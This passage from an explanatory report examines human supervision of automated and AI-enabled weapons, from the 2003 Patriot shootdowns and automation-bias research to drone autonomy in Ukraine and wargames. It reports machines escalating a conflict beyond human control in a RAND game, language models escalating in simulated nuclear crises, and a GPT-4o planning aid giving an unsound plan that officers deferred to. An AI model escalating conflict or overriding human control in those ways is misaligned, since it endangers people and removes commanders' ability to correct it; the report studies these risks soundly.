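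The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. When they received no answer, they fired a missile that killed the pilot and the navigator.

The British board found that the crew had about one minute to decide. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives less than ten seconds, while The Cove, an Australian Army website, gives three minutes from the classification to the aircraft's destruction. These figures may cover different intervals. The British figure is probably the most reliable, because the board had the wreckage, the flight recorder and witness statements.

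This crew had a minute, three times as long as the crew in the planner's ship example, but it had very little information to check. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery and could not see the wider air picture. It had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The Tornado's IFF also had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave the aircrew no warning.

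Waiting would still have helped, because the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But instructors had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The software's criteria were also very broad, covering anti-radiation missiles from around the world, and the board thought they should have reflected the known threat from Iraq. The board considered the crew fully trained, while FlightGlobal called the operators "newly trained". Both may be right, since a soldier can finish training with little experience.

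US Central Command, which ran the war, concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and found no negligence, according to American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). It blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder. The British board's longer list of causes is more useful, because friendly transponders often fail to reply. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the encrypted IFF mode performed very poorly in Iraq, as it had in many exercises. A crew that treats a missing reply as a sign of an enemy therefore needs another way to check.

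### The F/A-18

After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second check before any launch. They left Patriot in automatic mode but had crews put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until somebody returned it to "ready". On April 2, Patriot nevertheless shot down a Navy F/A-18 returning to its aircraft carrier, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Central Command's account, reported in The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), differs from Hawley's.

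| | Central Command | Hawley |
|---|---|---|
| What the crews saw | The F/A-18, which they mistook for a missile | A false missile track caused by electromagnetic interference |
| How the launch happened | A command center ordered two missiles launched | The tactical director ordered launchers to "ready", and the automatic mode fired |
| How the missile reached the aircraft | The crews had been tracking it | The missile's own seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for a target that did not exist |
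| Discipline | No action warranted | An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director |

Both accounts of the discipline may be true, since a headquarters can reject a board's recommendation. The other differences matter more because they suggest different remedies.

In Central Command's account, two batteries and the command center all made the same mistake, and each became more confident because the others agreed. This is a real example of the problem with having several officers approve one fused track.

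In Hawley's version, the director wanted the launchers prepared but did not intend to fire. The director either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode, in which returning a launcher to "ready" amounted to an order to shoot. More skepticism about the radar track might not have prevented this, because the director misunderstood what the order would do.

The missile could be stopped in flight, but this did not save the pilot. The Army board thought there was enough evidence to abort the attack after launch. Hawley considered this judgment hindsight and thought the reprimand undeserved.

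### Why did crews trust Patriot so much?

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower, where friendly aircraft also fly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, crews had instructions not to use the automatic mode. This changed in the 1991 Gulf War because people could not manage every step of a ballistic missile engagement in time. Hawley writes that Patriot's apparent success then made the Army complacent. He warned about the risks in a 1992 paper, but the Army later reduced its crews' training and experience.

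Patriot controllers spent the 12 years before the Iraq war training mainly against ballistic missiles. In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army conceded that some of the skills controllers needed to track other air traffic had "atrophied". Tests had already shown that the software sometimes misclassified aircraft, but Hawley's 2007 review found that this information never reached operator training.

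The crews' level of trust in the software would have suited a war with far more enemy missiles. The Defense Science Board counted about 41,000 coalition sorties and only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. Suppose, for illustration, that the software mistook one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile. It would produce about four false alarms along with the nine real ones, so nearly a third of all alarms would be false. With the same air traffic and 900 enemy missiles, fewer than one alarm in 200 would be false.

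An operator should trust the software's alarms much less in the first war than in the second, even though the software is equally accurate in both. The Defense Science Board similarly wrote that training operators to trust the software suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for Iraq.

### What changed afterward?

The Air Force, which had operational control of Patriot, barred the batteries from firing without its specific approval, even in self-defense. Hawley thought this effectively removed Patriot from the fight, because ballistic missiles often leave too little time to get approval. Iraq fired no more of them, so nobody learned whether one would have got past Patriot because of the restriction. Similar restrictions were still in force in 2017.

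Other changes addressed the causes more directly. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* lists satellite radios for battalion command posts and software that better classifies and matches radar tracks. The British commander who reviewed the Tornado inquiry recommended an IFF check after every takeoff and a cockpit warning for every kind of transponder failure.

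Army instructors added incidents like those of 2003 to their courses and taught operators how to question a classification. However, Hawley reported in 2017 that the courses were not much longer than before and that operators still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient.

### Wrong approvals, wrong refusals and late vetoes

A supervisor can fail by accepting a wrong recommendation, rejecting a right one, or noticing a problem too late to act. The risk from each failure depends on the control mode.

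| Failure | Example | Mode it threatens most | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting a wrong recommendation | The crew approves an attack on a friendly aircraft | Human in the loop | The approval is supposed to catch the mistake |
| Rejecting a right recommendation | The crew refuses to fire at a real missile | Human in the loop | The weapon cannot fire without approval |
| Noticing too late | The crew recognizes the aircraft after launch | Human on the loop | The weapon fires while nobody objects |

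When humans are out of the loop, no supervisor can make these mistakes during the attack, but a commander can still trust the weapon too much when deciding to activate it.

When a human is on the loop, meaning the weapon acts unless the operator stops it, it can be hard to tell whether the operator wrongly accepted the software's judgment or noticed the problem too late. An operator who studied a track and agreed with the software leaves the same record as one who was looking elsewhere, because neither pressed anything. To tell the two apart, investigators would need to know what the operator had looked at, and when.

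Automation bias is the usual explanation for why people wrongly accept an automated system's output. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines it as over-reliance on such a system, which can lead people to favor its output even when other information contradicts it. The crew that shot down the Tornado fits this definition only partly. They trusted the classification, as they had been taught to, but they had little information that contradicted it. They might have waited if they had been more skeptical, but a working data link would have given them a reason to doubt the classification even if they trusted the system.

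Mistaken refusals to fire get less attention than friendly shootdowns, partly because they are harder to see. Hawley warns that crews who trust the automation too little can be overwhelmed in a large missile attack because they do not let it work fast enough. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes early periods when people overrate a technology and later "trust gaps" when they underrate it. Patriot's history fits this pattern fairly well, with unquestioning trust before the accidents and tight restrictions after them.

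Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defense center, worried mainly that operators would notice problems too late. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley cites considerable evidence that people who only monitor a system are slower to detect trouble and take back control. Busy operators miss things too. In the drone experiment by Cummings and Mitchell, unnoticed problems caused most of the delay.

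### Who relies on an AI aid too much?

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting. It tested when people would change their answers in response to advice while identifying aircraft. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 from each of nine countries, including the United States, Britain, China and Russia. They were members of the public, not soldiers. Some received advice from a human and others from an AI system, and Horowitz and Kahn varied how competent they said the adviser was.

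Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, while people with a little more relied on it too much. The effect leveled off among those with the most background. They compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, general trust in AI and how the aid was described. The description matters for procurement because a crew's opinion of a new system may depend on what the manufacturer or an instructor says about it before anyone has used it.

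The curve is a reason to be careful with short introductory courses, which might lead soldiers who distrust a machine to trust it too much. But Horowitz and Kahn measured people's background rather than assigning it, and people who know a lot about AI may also differ from others in education or age. The experiment therefore does not show that more training would make a particular soldier more careful.

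Lushenko's survey found that cadets trusted AI-enabled weapons more than senior officers did, but it measured attitudes more than behavior. The cadets may have been overconfident because they had limited knowledge, but the gap could also reflect age, rank or combat experience. The officers' reluctance to trust autonomous lethal strikes is not necessarily a bias, since they may have judged the risk correctly.

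Horowitz and Kahn cite research by Chong and colleagues in which people with low self-confidence were more willing to rely on AI, while highly confident people sometimes unfairly rejected its advice. Some participants blamed themselves for the AI's mistakes and kept relying on it even when it performed badly. An operator who has just made a mistake may therefore be especially likely to accept an error by the machine.

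### Would people do better without the machine?

Defenders of automation point out that unaided people also shoot at the wrong targets. A fair evaluation would therefore compare errors with and without the machine, and a few shocking accidents are not enough evidence to do that.

Suppose that 1,000 friendly aircraft pass an air defense battery and, for simplicity, that the crew's checks never introduce new mistakes. The numbers in this table are invented.

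| Who identifies the aircraft | Friendly aircraft attacked |
|---|---|
| A crew without the software | 20 |
| The software, with nobody checking | 10 |
| The software and a trusting crew that catches 2 of its 10 mistakes | 8 |
| The software and a careful crew that catches 7 of its 10 mistakes | 3 |

The trusting crew has a serious automation bias, but it attacks fewer than half as many friendly aircraft as the crew without software. A commander deciding whether to use the software should compare 20 with 8, and one deciding whether to spend more on training should compare 8 with 3. Both also need to know how many enemy missiles get through in each case, since a crew that never fired would shoot down no friendly aircraft.

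Patriot's record in 2003 provides only part of this comparison. The system clearly missed fewer missiles than people alone could have. It engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas, and none caused any damage. The Army counted nine successes, while the Defense Science Board counted eight and one probable success. According to Hawley, people could not have handled these engagements directly.

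Two of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18 percent, were against friendly aircraft, which is about one for every 20,500 coalition flights. The percentage is more useful to an operator deciding how far to trust an alarm, while pilots can use the rate per flight to judge how dangerous a flight is. Nobody has a comparable figure for how many friendly aircraft an unaided crew with ordinary radar screens would have shot down.

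People made mistakes in that war too. A US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot battery that its pilot mistook for an enemy one, though nobody was hurt. In December 2024, during the fighting against the Houthis, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a Navy F/A-18. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* attributes the shootdown and a near miss to many causes, some of them systemic, at a time when attacks were putting extra stress on crews and their equipment. It makes little sense to classify an accident with so many causes as purely human or purely mechanical error.

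Crews also rely on other people, whose advice can mislead them too, as happened when the batteries reinforced each other's mistake over Karbala. Horowitz and Kahn's comparison of human and AI advisers helps answer whether soldiers accept bad advice from a colleague as readily as from software. If they do, removing the software would not cure the problem.

### What improves supervision?

Many experts recommend better training, clearer displays and more staff, but few have measured how much these help. Kahn and colleagues studied Tesla's Autopilot, Boeing and Airbus aircraft, and Army and Navy air defense, and concluded that training, design and organizational processes can reduce automation bias. Case studies like these are good for finding possible remedies but can't show how many errors each would prevent.

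The Army tried several remedies together in a 2006 test of new Patriot software. It also added a fire coordination center to the battalion command post, because it no longer thought two people in a van were enough to run an engagement. The center was meant to give commanders a better picture of the airspace, much like the combat information center on a Navy cruiser. Hawley reports that friendly shootdowns and the conditions that lead to them were still far too frequent in the test.

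The test unit had completed its scheduled training, but its crews had not reached the required standard, so the result does not prove that the center or the software was useless. It is better evidence that new equipment does not compensate for poor preparation. Army evaluators concluded that operators needed more training to use the new software than the current standard provided.

Hawley wants training to include difficult and ambiguous cases, so that crews learn when to trust the system and when to question it. Before the war, the Army had relied heavily on what its own investigators called "rote drills". An operator can perform a drill perfectly and still not know what to do when a friendly aircraft fails to answer. His proposal is sensible and consistent with the accidents, but he gives no figures comparing crews trained this way with crews trained the old way.

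If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 accident is right, an obvious improvement would be for the director's screen to state that returning a launcher to "ready" will cause it to fire. A display could also show which facts support a classification and which are missing, so that a missile symbol doesn't hide the lack of an IFF reply. Designers would have to test such changes with real crews, since extra information can also distract, as the schedule predictions did in Cummings and Mitchell's experiment.

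The evidence on staffing is somewhat better. The *FleetScape* pilots had better awareness with five drones than with ten, which supports giving each operator fewer machines but does not show that assigning more people to one machine would help. The F/A-18 case suggests that extra people add little protection when they all rely on the same mistaken report. A second operator is more useful with a separate source of information and the authority to stop the attack.

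Keeping trained people in the job may be just as important. Hawley argues that routine Army personnel practices move operators to other jobs too soon. He also doubts that any training can make people reliable at monitoring a nearly autonomous weapon for long periods. In his view, an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automated, even if the crew is nominally supervising it.

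### From the laboratory to combat

Horowitz and Kahn defend surveying the public by arguing that relatively junior personnel identify aircraft, and that there is no reason to expect these personnel to do the task differently from the public. This is plausible for recognizing a shape but less so for deciding whether to trust a machine. The Army had spent years teaching Patriot crews to trust their system, and the survey's participants had no such training.

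Danger and time pressure make the survey results harder to apply to combat. Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, but they expect short deadlines to make automation bias more likely. Air defense combines very high stakes with very short deadlines, so these effects may counteract each other. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado believed a missile was about to hit them. A survey can't reproduce that experience, and a short experiment can't reproduce weeks of watching a screen on which almost nothing happens.

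Public evidence on how serving soldiers use current AI decision aids is still scarce. Lushenko's officers only read about imagined systems, and the *FleetScape* pilots had no targets to attack, so neither study can show how often a soldier would accept a wrong target from a modern AI aid.

Combat records show how people supervise weapons under real conditions, but investigators mainly study failures. An operator who correctly stops an attack on a friendly aircraft may get only a line in a log. One famous exception is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly reported a warning of an American nuclear attack as a malfunction. His case shows that a person can overrule a machine under extreme pressure, but not how often people do. To estimate that, a force would have to record correct and mistaken vetoes as carefully as it records shootdowns.

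## Does the speed of war force humans out of the loop?

Some officers and analysts think that people will have to stop approving attacks because they are too slow, however well they judge targets. The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Machines decide to attack faster than people do.
2. In combat, the faster side gains an advantage.
3. Opponents will stop requiring human approval to get that advantage.
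4. A force that keeps human approval will therefore lose.

David Petraeus, a retired general who commanded US forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, wrote *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026) with Flanagan. The Foreign Affairs essay, republished by the website QOSHE, argues that "the side that waits for human approval before acting will lose". The US targeting doctrine of April 2026 suggests only that faster wars "may require" completely autonomous systems, according to NDTV.

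CNAS (2021), a Washington research institute, reported that Chinese scholars were already writing about a battlefield "singularity", at which combat outpaces human control, and that some Americans called a similar idea "hyperwar". A 2026 article in Small Wars Journal takes the idea furthest. It predicts that in a war between militaries with artificial general intelligence, which none has today, the side that slows down to let humans intervene will have its forces shattered. Even this article would still leave the decision to start a war to people, because false alerts have brought the world close to nuclear war before.

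Petraeus and Flanagan also want less autonomy than their slogan suggests. They would have people decide when to escalate and whether a strike serves political objectives. In one example, a commander lets autonomous systems attack armored vehicles in a defined corridor but requires human confirmation for any target within 500 meters of a hospital or school. A force following this advice would sometimes have to wait for approval, and if jamming cut the link near a hospital, it could not attack the target. Petraeus and Flanagan therefore disagree with defenders of human approval mainly about which attacks need it.

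### When does approval take too long?

Machines make many individual decisions faster than people, but a fast decision can still be wrong. Jules Hurst warns in a Modern War Institute article that machine-learning software recognizes patterns reliably only in conditions like those it was trained on.

Whether the human delay matters depends on the deadline. The times in this table are invented.

| Task | All steps except approval | Approval | Time available | Does approval make the attack too late? |
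|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept a missile near a ship | 24 seconds | 8 seconds | 30 seconds | Yes |
| Hit a truck with a distant rocket battery | 10 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | Yes |
| Hit the same truck from an armed drone overhead | 3 minutes | 2 minutes | 11 minutes | No |
| Hit a headquarters building | 10 hours | 10 minutes | Several days | No |

The speed argument is strongest for missile defense, where a commander can do nothing during the attack to create more time. It is weaker for the truck, because moving an armed drone closer saves more time than removing the officer from the decision. Faster machines can therefore leave more time for human approval. Petraeus and Flanagan expect autonomous formations to save the time that staffs spend preparing options and relaying orders, and a force could save much of that time while still having a person approve the attack.

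However, faster machines make the remaining human delay more noticeable. If software cut the preparation for the headquarters strike from ten hours to ten minutes, approval would take half the total time. An impatient commander might then see the approving officer as the bottleneck, even though the building would still be there the next day.

In campaign planning, the slowest steps are often logistical or diplomatic, and software that picks targets in a second will not shorten them. A supply ship that travels 9,000 kilometers at 20 knots needs about ten days. An allied government may need longer to decide whether aircraft can use its bases.

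The number of targets can also overwhelm people. In offensive operations, a force can often solve this by adding staff, but a ship's crew facing six missiles at once cannot. The United States carried out over 13,000 strikes on Iran in 39 days in 2026, or about 330 a day, according to CNAS's *Losing the War of the Future* (2026). If an officer spent 20 minutes reviewing each strike, the reviews would take about 110 hours a day. Fourteen officers working eight-hour shifts could do that, which is a small number for a campaign of that size.

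Cyber defense may be closer to missile defense. Developments Today's *The Army is testing how far autonomous cyber defense should go* describes an exercise in which Army officials, US Cyber Command and executives from 14 technology companies imagined a 2027 crisis in the Indo-Pacific that escalated into attacks on American military networks. They concluded that defense at human speed might no longer be enough against AI that adapts its attacks. Technology companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, but it is plausible. Automatic action is easier to accept in cyber defense because an administrator can usually reconnect a computer that the software isolated by mistake.

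### Does the faster side win?

A faster shooter often wins a duel, but wars also depend on whether the attacks serve a workable strategy. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Palantir's Maven Smart System, which helps staffs find and process targets, sped up American targeting in Iran. But Iran still launched over 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones. CNAS noted that in June, more than two months after the fighting stopped, the Iranian regime was still in place and still tightly controlled the Strait of Hormuz.

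The Iran war is an imperfect test of the speed argument. The United States might have done worse with slower targeting, and Iran did not gain its position by approving attacks faster. But the war shows that a force can hit thousands of targets quickly without getting the political result it wants.

Petraeus and Flanagan's historical examples also concern how quickly militaries adapt, rather than how quickly they approve strikes. They write that the United States spent 13 years in Vietnam before it changed its strategy, and eight years in Afghanistan before it developed an effective one. Faster approval of individual strikes would not have shortened either delay. They also compare Ukraine, which updates its drone software every two weeks, with NATO, which takes 15 to 20 months to revise doctrine. Faster strike approval would not speed up those revisions either. An army could learn much faster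 from its mistakes and still have an officer approve every attack.

Autonomous machines may also be useful without deciding the outcome. In *Aquatic Tiger*, Garlauskas (2026) describes a wargame about long-range underwater drones in a conflict over Taiwan. The drones showed promise for surveillance before the conflict, dealing with mines and swarming attacks in chokepoints, but were vulnerable in the shallow, constricted waters of the Taiwan Strait. He concluded that large numbers of them would help but not be decisive.

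### Ukraine: why drones finish attacks by themselves

In Ukraine, jamming is the main pressure toward autonomy. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones knowing that the enemy will jam or falsify their control signals within minutes. A drone that needs a pilot until impact may then miss, however quickly the pilot decides.

The usual remedy is terminal guidance, in which software steers the last part of the flight. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst with Ukraine's 413th unmanned systems regiment, describes a common version in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The operator finds and marks a target on the video feed, and the software then tracks it and keeps steering toward it if the connection fails. Connections can also fail without jamming. The Hornet attack drone, for example, communicates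 through a Starlink satellite terminal, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellites.

The Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a drone made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law, has an onboard computer that takes control for the last 500 meters. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) reports that dozens of Ukrainian units use it, which shows that the drone has moved beyond trials but not how often it hits. The company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told NPR that far superior technology "can make you 10,000 times more effective", a sales claim for which he gave no measurement.

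The table separates what forces use in 2026 from what they may use later.

| Function | Status in 2026 | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Remote control throughout the flight | Standard, with an estimated 200,000 launches a month | Fly the drone and choose the target |
| Locking on to a marked target | Common on Ukrainian drones | Choose and mark the target |
| Navigating by comparing camera images with stored maps | Available on some systems | Plan the mission and usually choose the target |
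| Finding and striking targets without continuous control | Thousands of drones among millions | Send the drone to an area with instructions |
| Formations that coordinate their own attacks | A forecast | Set the purpose and limits, and cancel the attack if the link works |

Drones that can find their own targets probably make up well under 1 percent of the total. In the December 2024 assault near Kharkiv, reportedly the first offensive operation that used only unmanned systems, Ukrainian pilots in separate places still watched shared video and coordinated their machines by hand. According to Petraeus and Flanagan, the pilots lost no machines to jamming because of careful planning and disciplined communications. A force can therefore sometimes keep human pilots in control by protecting their communication links.

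Sources disagree about how much of the targeting is left to software. Zhluktenko says humans are still significantly involved in every system now deployed, especially in choosing the target. But an expert in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* says AI helps to select and recognize targets in practically every video of long-range Ukrainian strikes on Russian supply lines. Zhluktenko may be describing the drones he knows best, while the expert may be counting software that finds a target again after an operator has chosen it. Still, the thousands of drones that Petraeus and Flanagan describe suggest that Zhluktenko's claim about every system is too strong.

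The farther a drone flies alone, the older its operator's information is when it attacks. A drone covers the last 500 meters in about 17 seconds at 30 meters per second, but a 200-kilometer flight at 50 meters per second takes more than an hour. An expert quoted by UNN argues that operators will remain necessary because a system error during a 200-kilometer flight could make the drone a threat to friendly forces or civilians.

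The Norwegian report *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* (Valle, 2026) describes drones that people still fly by hand until neural networks take over for the final approach. Valle thinks full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy, however, has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

The war in Ukraine is therefore strong evidence that armies will stop relying on a continuous link, but much weaker evidence that humans must stop choosing targets. Target lock lets an attack continue despite jamming without shortening the human decision.

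### Will opponents remove human approval?

Russian drones, like Ukrainian ones, increasingly fall back on onboard programming when they lose contact. China is investing heavily in what it calls "intelligentized warfare", which brings AI into command, targeting and the coordination of forces. Neither fact shows that Russia or China has decided to remove human approval from attacks in general. Planners should still take the possibility seriously, because a government could change its policy faster than an opponent could develop a defense.

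Forecasts about opponents also become outdated. In RAND's *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird expected Russia to rely on nuclear and hypersonic weapons instead of trying to match American autonomous weapons. Two years later Russia invaded Ukraine, and the war gave it an urgent reason to develop AI-enabled drones.

Even if an opponent stops requiring human approval, doing the same may not be the best response. Petraeus and Flanagan point out that the Chinese military has published doctrine on attacking enemy AI by corrupting data and disrupting algorithms. The United States could use similar methods. Suppose an enemy battery with 40 interceptors fires automatically at anything that looks like a missile. An attacker could exploit its speed by using cheap decoys to draw 30 interceptors, leaving 10 for real missiles. A human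 check would slow the battery down but might save some of those interceptors.

### RAND's game with thinking machines

The premises don't cover what happens when two fast forces face each other. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020) explored this with a wargame. Its lead author, Yuna Wong, described the scenario in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020). China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance against it, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong and her colleagues wanted to know whether a conflict could escalate at machine speed if machines made decisions at that speed.

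In the game, the speed of war did force humans out of the loop. The machines escalated in ways the human players had not expected and could not manage. Wong's team had wondered beforehand whether robots might destroy each other without anyone caring, but people died as the fighting grew, and the first deaths made the players take the conflict much more seriously.

The players also gave their systems more or less autonomy to signal resolve and commitment. A government could, for example, switch its missile defenses to automatic to show an opponent that hesitation by its officers will not help an attacker. But the opponent might miss the change or mistake it for preparation for an attack, and the government would have given up some control to send the message.

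RAND also concluded that crewed systems may deter better than uncrewed ones, but that replacing crewed systems with uncrewed ones may not look like a weaker commitment to an ally. An ally might therefore feel equally protected while an opponent feels less deterred. RAND expected machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those of de-escalation.

These findings come from one game about one imagined conflict. Someone had to decide how the machines would behave, and a different choice might have led to less escalation. The game shows how escalation could happen but not how likely it is. RAND called the work exploratory and recommended more games with other scenarios.

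Some also argue that robots make escalation less likely, because a government that loses only machines has less reason to retaliate. The Forge's *Autonomous and Automated Weapon Systems*, an Australian defense paper, reports this view but concludes that the weapons have uniquely destabilizing features. The RAND game partly supports both views, since the tone changed only when people died, but the machines had brought the conflict to that point.

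### What have other games found?

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games run in 2023 with experienced players, in which the rival's level of AI was randomly varied. It had no observable effect on the players' strategy, which suggests that knowing an opponent has advanced AI need not make leaders reckless. This does not contradict RAND, because CSIS tested how people chose a strategy, while the trouble in RAND's game came from machines acting after people had made their choices.

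*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes two war games held at the US Army War College in July 2025, which involved AI that helps with planning but no autonomous weapons. In one, officers planned operations for the Army's Pacific command with Donovan, a tool running the language model GPT-4o. The team asked Donovan for a solution as soon as the rules allowed. Its plan looked sound but didn't account for limits on resources. The players noticed the problem half an hour into the game, but one of them still deferred to Donovan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The delay in correcting the plan nearly made them lose the game.

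A fast answer can slow a staff down. If Donovan saved the officers 20 minutes of planning but they spent 30 minutes following a bad plan, they would have lost 10 minutes overall.

In the other exercise, Army strategists had to recommend a US response to a Chinese cyberattack. Their final proposal was far less aggressive than the AI's initial recommendation. It was not necessarily better, because neither the strategists nor the AI considered Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones might have accounted for the resource limits or mentioned Taiwan without prompting.

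By 2026, Kenneth Payne, a British scholar of strategy, had set leading language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. According to War on the Rocks, his preprint suggests that the common practice of training models on people's ratings of their answers may encourage escalation.

In a September 2026 article for War on the Rocks, League and Dawson suggest instead that escalation depends more on the objectives of the game than on a tendency in the models. When they gave the models no specific goals and let them invent moves instead of choosing from a menu, the first run avoided war. They ran each of their three cases only a few times, so they say they cannot tell which explanation is right or which of the two changes mattered. If they are right about objectives, a commander who tells software to "win the exchange" may get a much more aggressive response than one who tells it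 to protect a port.

None of these games directly tests whether removing human approval wins battles. *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues, 2020) comes closer. It adapted a commercial tabletop game to include remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles, so the two can be compared in small battles between American and Russian forces. But the designers had to supply the rules and the odds of each engagement, so the game mostly shows what follows from their assumptions. A field trial with real jamming would be better evidence.

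### What can a force gain by waiting?

Delay can give leaders time to signal to an opponent, verify information and stop an attack that no longer makes sense. Metcalf and Wilcox warned in a podcast for the Army War College's War Room (2026) that machines may rush people into decisions that are tactically efficient but strategically disastrous.

Signals matter most between nuclear powers. Laird argues that acting faster than an opponent can respond is more dangerous against a nuclear-armed state than it was against Iraq or Serbia. In his example, set around 2030, Russia has invaded a Baltic state, and NATO sends autonomous swarms against Russian air defenses and command posts in Kaliningrad. NATO intends only to expel the invaders, but Russian leaders may think it is attacking systems that their nuclear forces also need, and may consider using nuclear weapons before they lose the ability to.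 A pause would give NATO a chance to explain its aims and Russia a chance to accept a way out.

A pause in fighting can fail if machines misread it. Laird worries that weapons programmed to exploit every tactical opportunity would treat an enemy's restraint as weakness and attack harder. A person might make the same mistake, but could also connect the pause with a message from a diplomat.

Time can also allow a force to verify a target. In Iran, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guard naval base in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. The Pentagon announced an investigation, and it is too early to say whether more time would have prevented the strike. According to NDTV, some targeting experts told Bloomberg that more automation could help prevent such mistakes, for example by checking targets against public sites such as Google Maps and flagging anomalies. This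 would make verification faster, but somebody would still need time to look at the warning.

The ability to stop an autonomous weapon is valuable because its software may repeat a mistake. Hurst points out in the Modern War Institute article that a human driver who hits a pedestrian will stop at once, but a self-driving car might keep going. Similarly, a weapon that misidentifies one ambulance may also misidentify the next five.

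A calculation with invented numbers shows how waiting can be better than attacking immediately. Suppose that destroying an enemy headquarters earns 10 points, mistakenly attacking a civilian building loses 100, and there is a 5 percent chance that the target is civilian. Attacking now has an expected value of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = 4.5. Waiting an hour lets analysts catch any mistake, but there is a 30 percent chance that the headquarters will move in that time. The expected value of waiting is 0.95 × 0.7 × 10, or about 6.7, so waiting is better.

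If the target might instead be a missile launcher, waiting gives it a 30 percent chance to fire and do 50 points of damage. The expected value of waiting falls to 0.95 × (0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50) = −7.6, so attacking now becomes the better choice, though the law may still forbid it. The calculation shows why the value of waiting an hour depends so much on the target.

In *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urges Congress to require a minimum level of human involvement in decisions to use lethal force, citing military effectiveness and risk. Congress would have to define that minimum carefully, because requiring approval of every shot would make some missile defenses useless, while accepting any earlier human decision would change very little.

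### What if a force cannot afford to wait?

The best argument against delay is that a force can wait only while it survives. If an enemy's first attack destroys its radars, radios and launchers, more time to think won't help its leaders because they will have nothing left to command. *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, an article from the US Army War College Press, warns that American advantages will erode in a long war if adversaries field autonomous systems faster, adapt countermeasures sooner and produce more weapons.

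A RAND study for the US Air Force partly supports this reply. It found that the United States will probably be less able to deter opponents if it falls behind in the technology, concepts and doctrine of a new era. But it also found that individual technologies are rarely the main cause when deterrence fails, and that the danger is greatest when several combine to worsen older problems. Removing human approval from one type of weapon is therefore unlikely to decide whether a war starts.

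The fear of losing everything at once is also dangerous. Laird argues that a state facing machine-speed weapons will feel pressure to strike first, because it may be much weaker if it waits. If both sides respond by removing human approval, neither gains a lasting lead in speed, and both have less time to discover that an alarm is false.

A force can reduce this pressure without automating every attack. It can disperse its launchers, keep backup communications and let missile defenses fire automatically within strict limits. If the defenses work, officers have more time to decide whether to strike back. The important distinction is between intercepting an incoming missile and attacking the place it came from, because automatic retaliation could turn a false track into an attack on another country.

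Petraeus and Flanagan also warn that even limited automation can set off a flash war that no commander intended. To keep accidents from escalating into such a war, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modeled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which governments would share information about the AI-enabled systems they deploy.

Sharing information is more realistic for rival governments than a mutual promise to keep a person approving every attack. An opponent cannot tell from outside whether a weapon requires human approval, and a crew could change the setting minutes after an inspector left. Governments could start sharing information without solving that problem, and a working channel would let one government explain a mistaken attack before the other responded.

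## How is a force's readiness to command autonomous systems assessed?

In 2018, the US Army War College asked whether the Army could command on a battlefield shared with robots. That question is too broad to test as written. A brigade that directs ten supply trucks well in a desert exercise might lose track of ten armed vehicles in a town while an enemy jams its radios. An assessor therefore has to choose a unit, a set of machines and an opponent, and decide in advance which results would count as failure. The table shows these choices for a hypothetical brigade.

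| Part of the question | A version that an assessor could test |
|---|---|
| Which unit? | One brigade headquarters with its normal staff and no help from the manufacturers |
| Which systems? | 12 armed ground robots that need approval for each attack, four air defense guns that fire unless an operator stops them, 40 surveillance drones, and 20 supply trucks that nobody watches |
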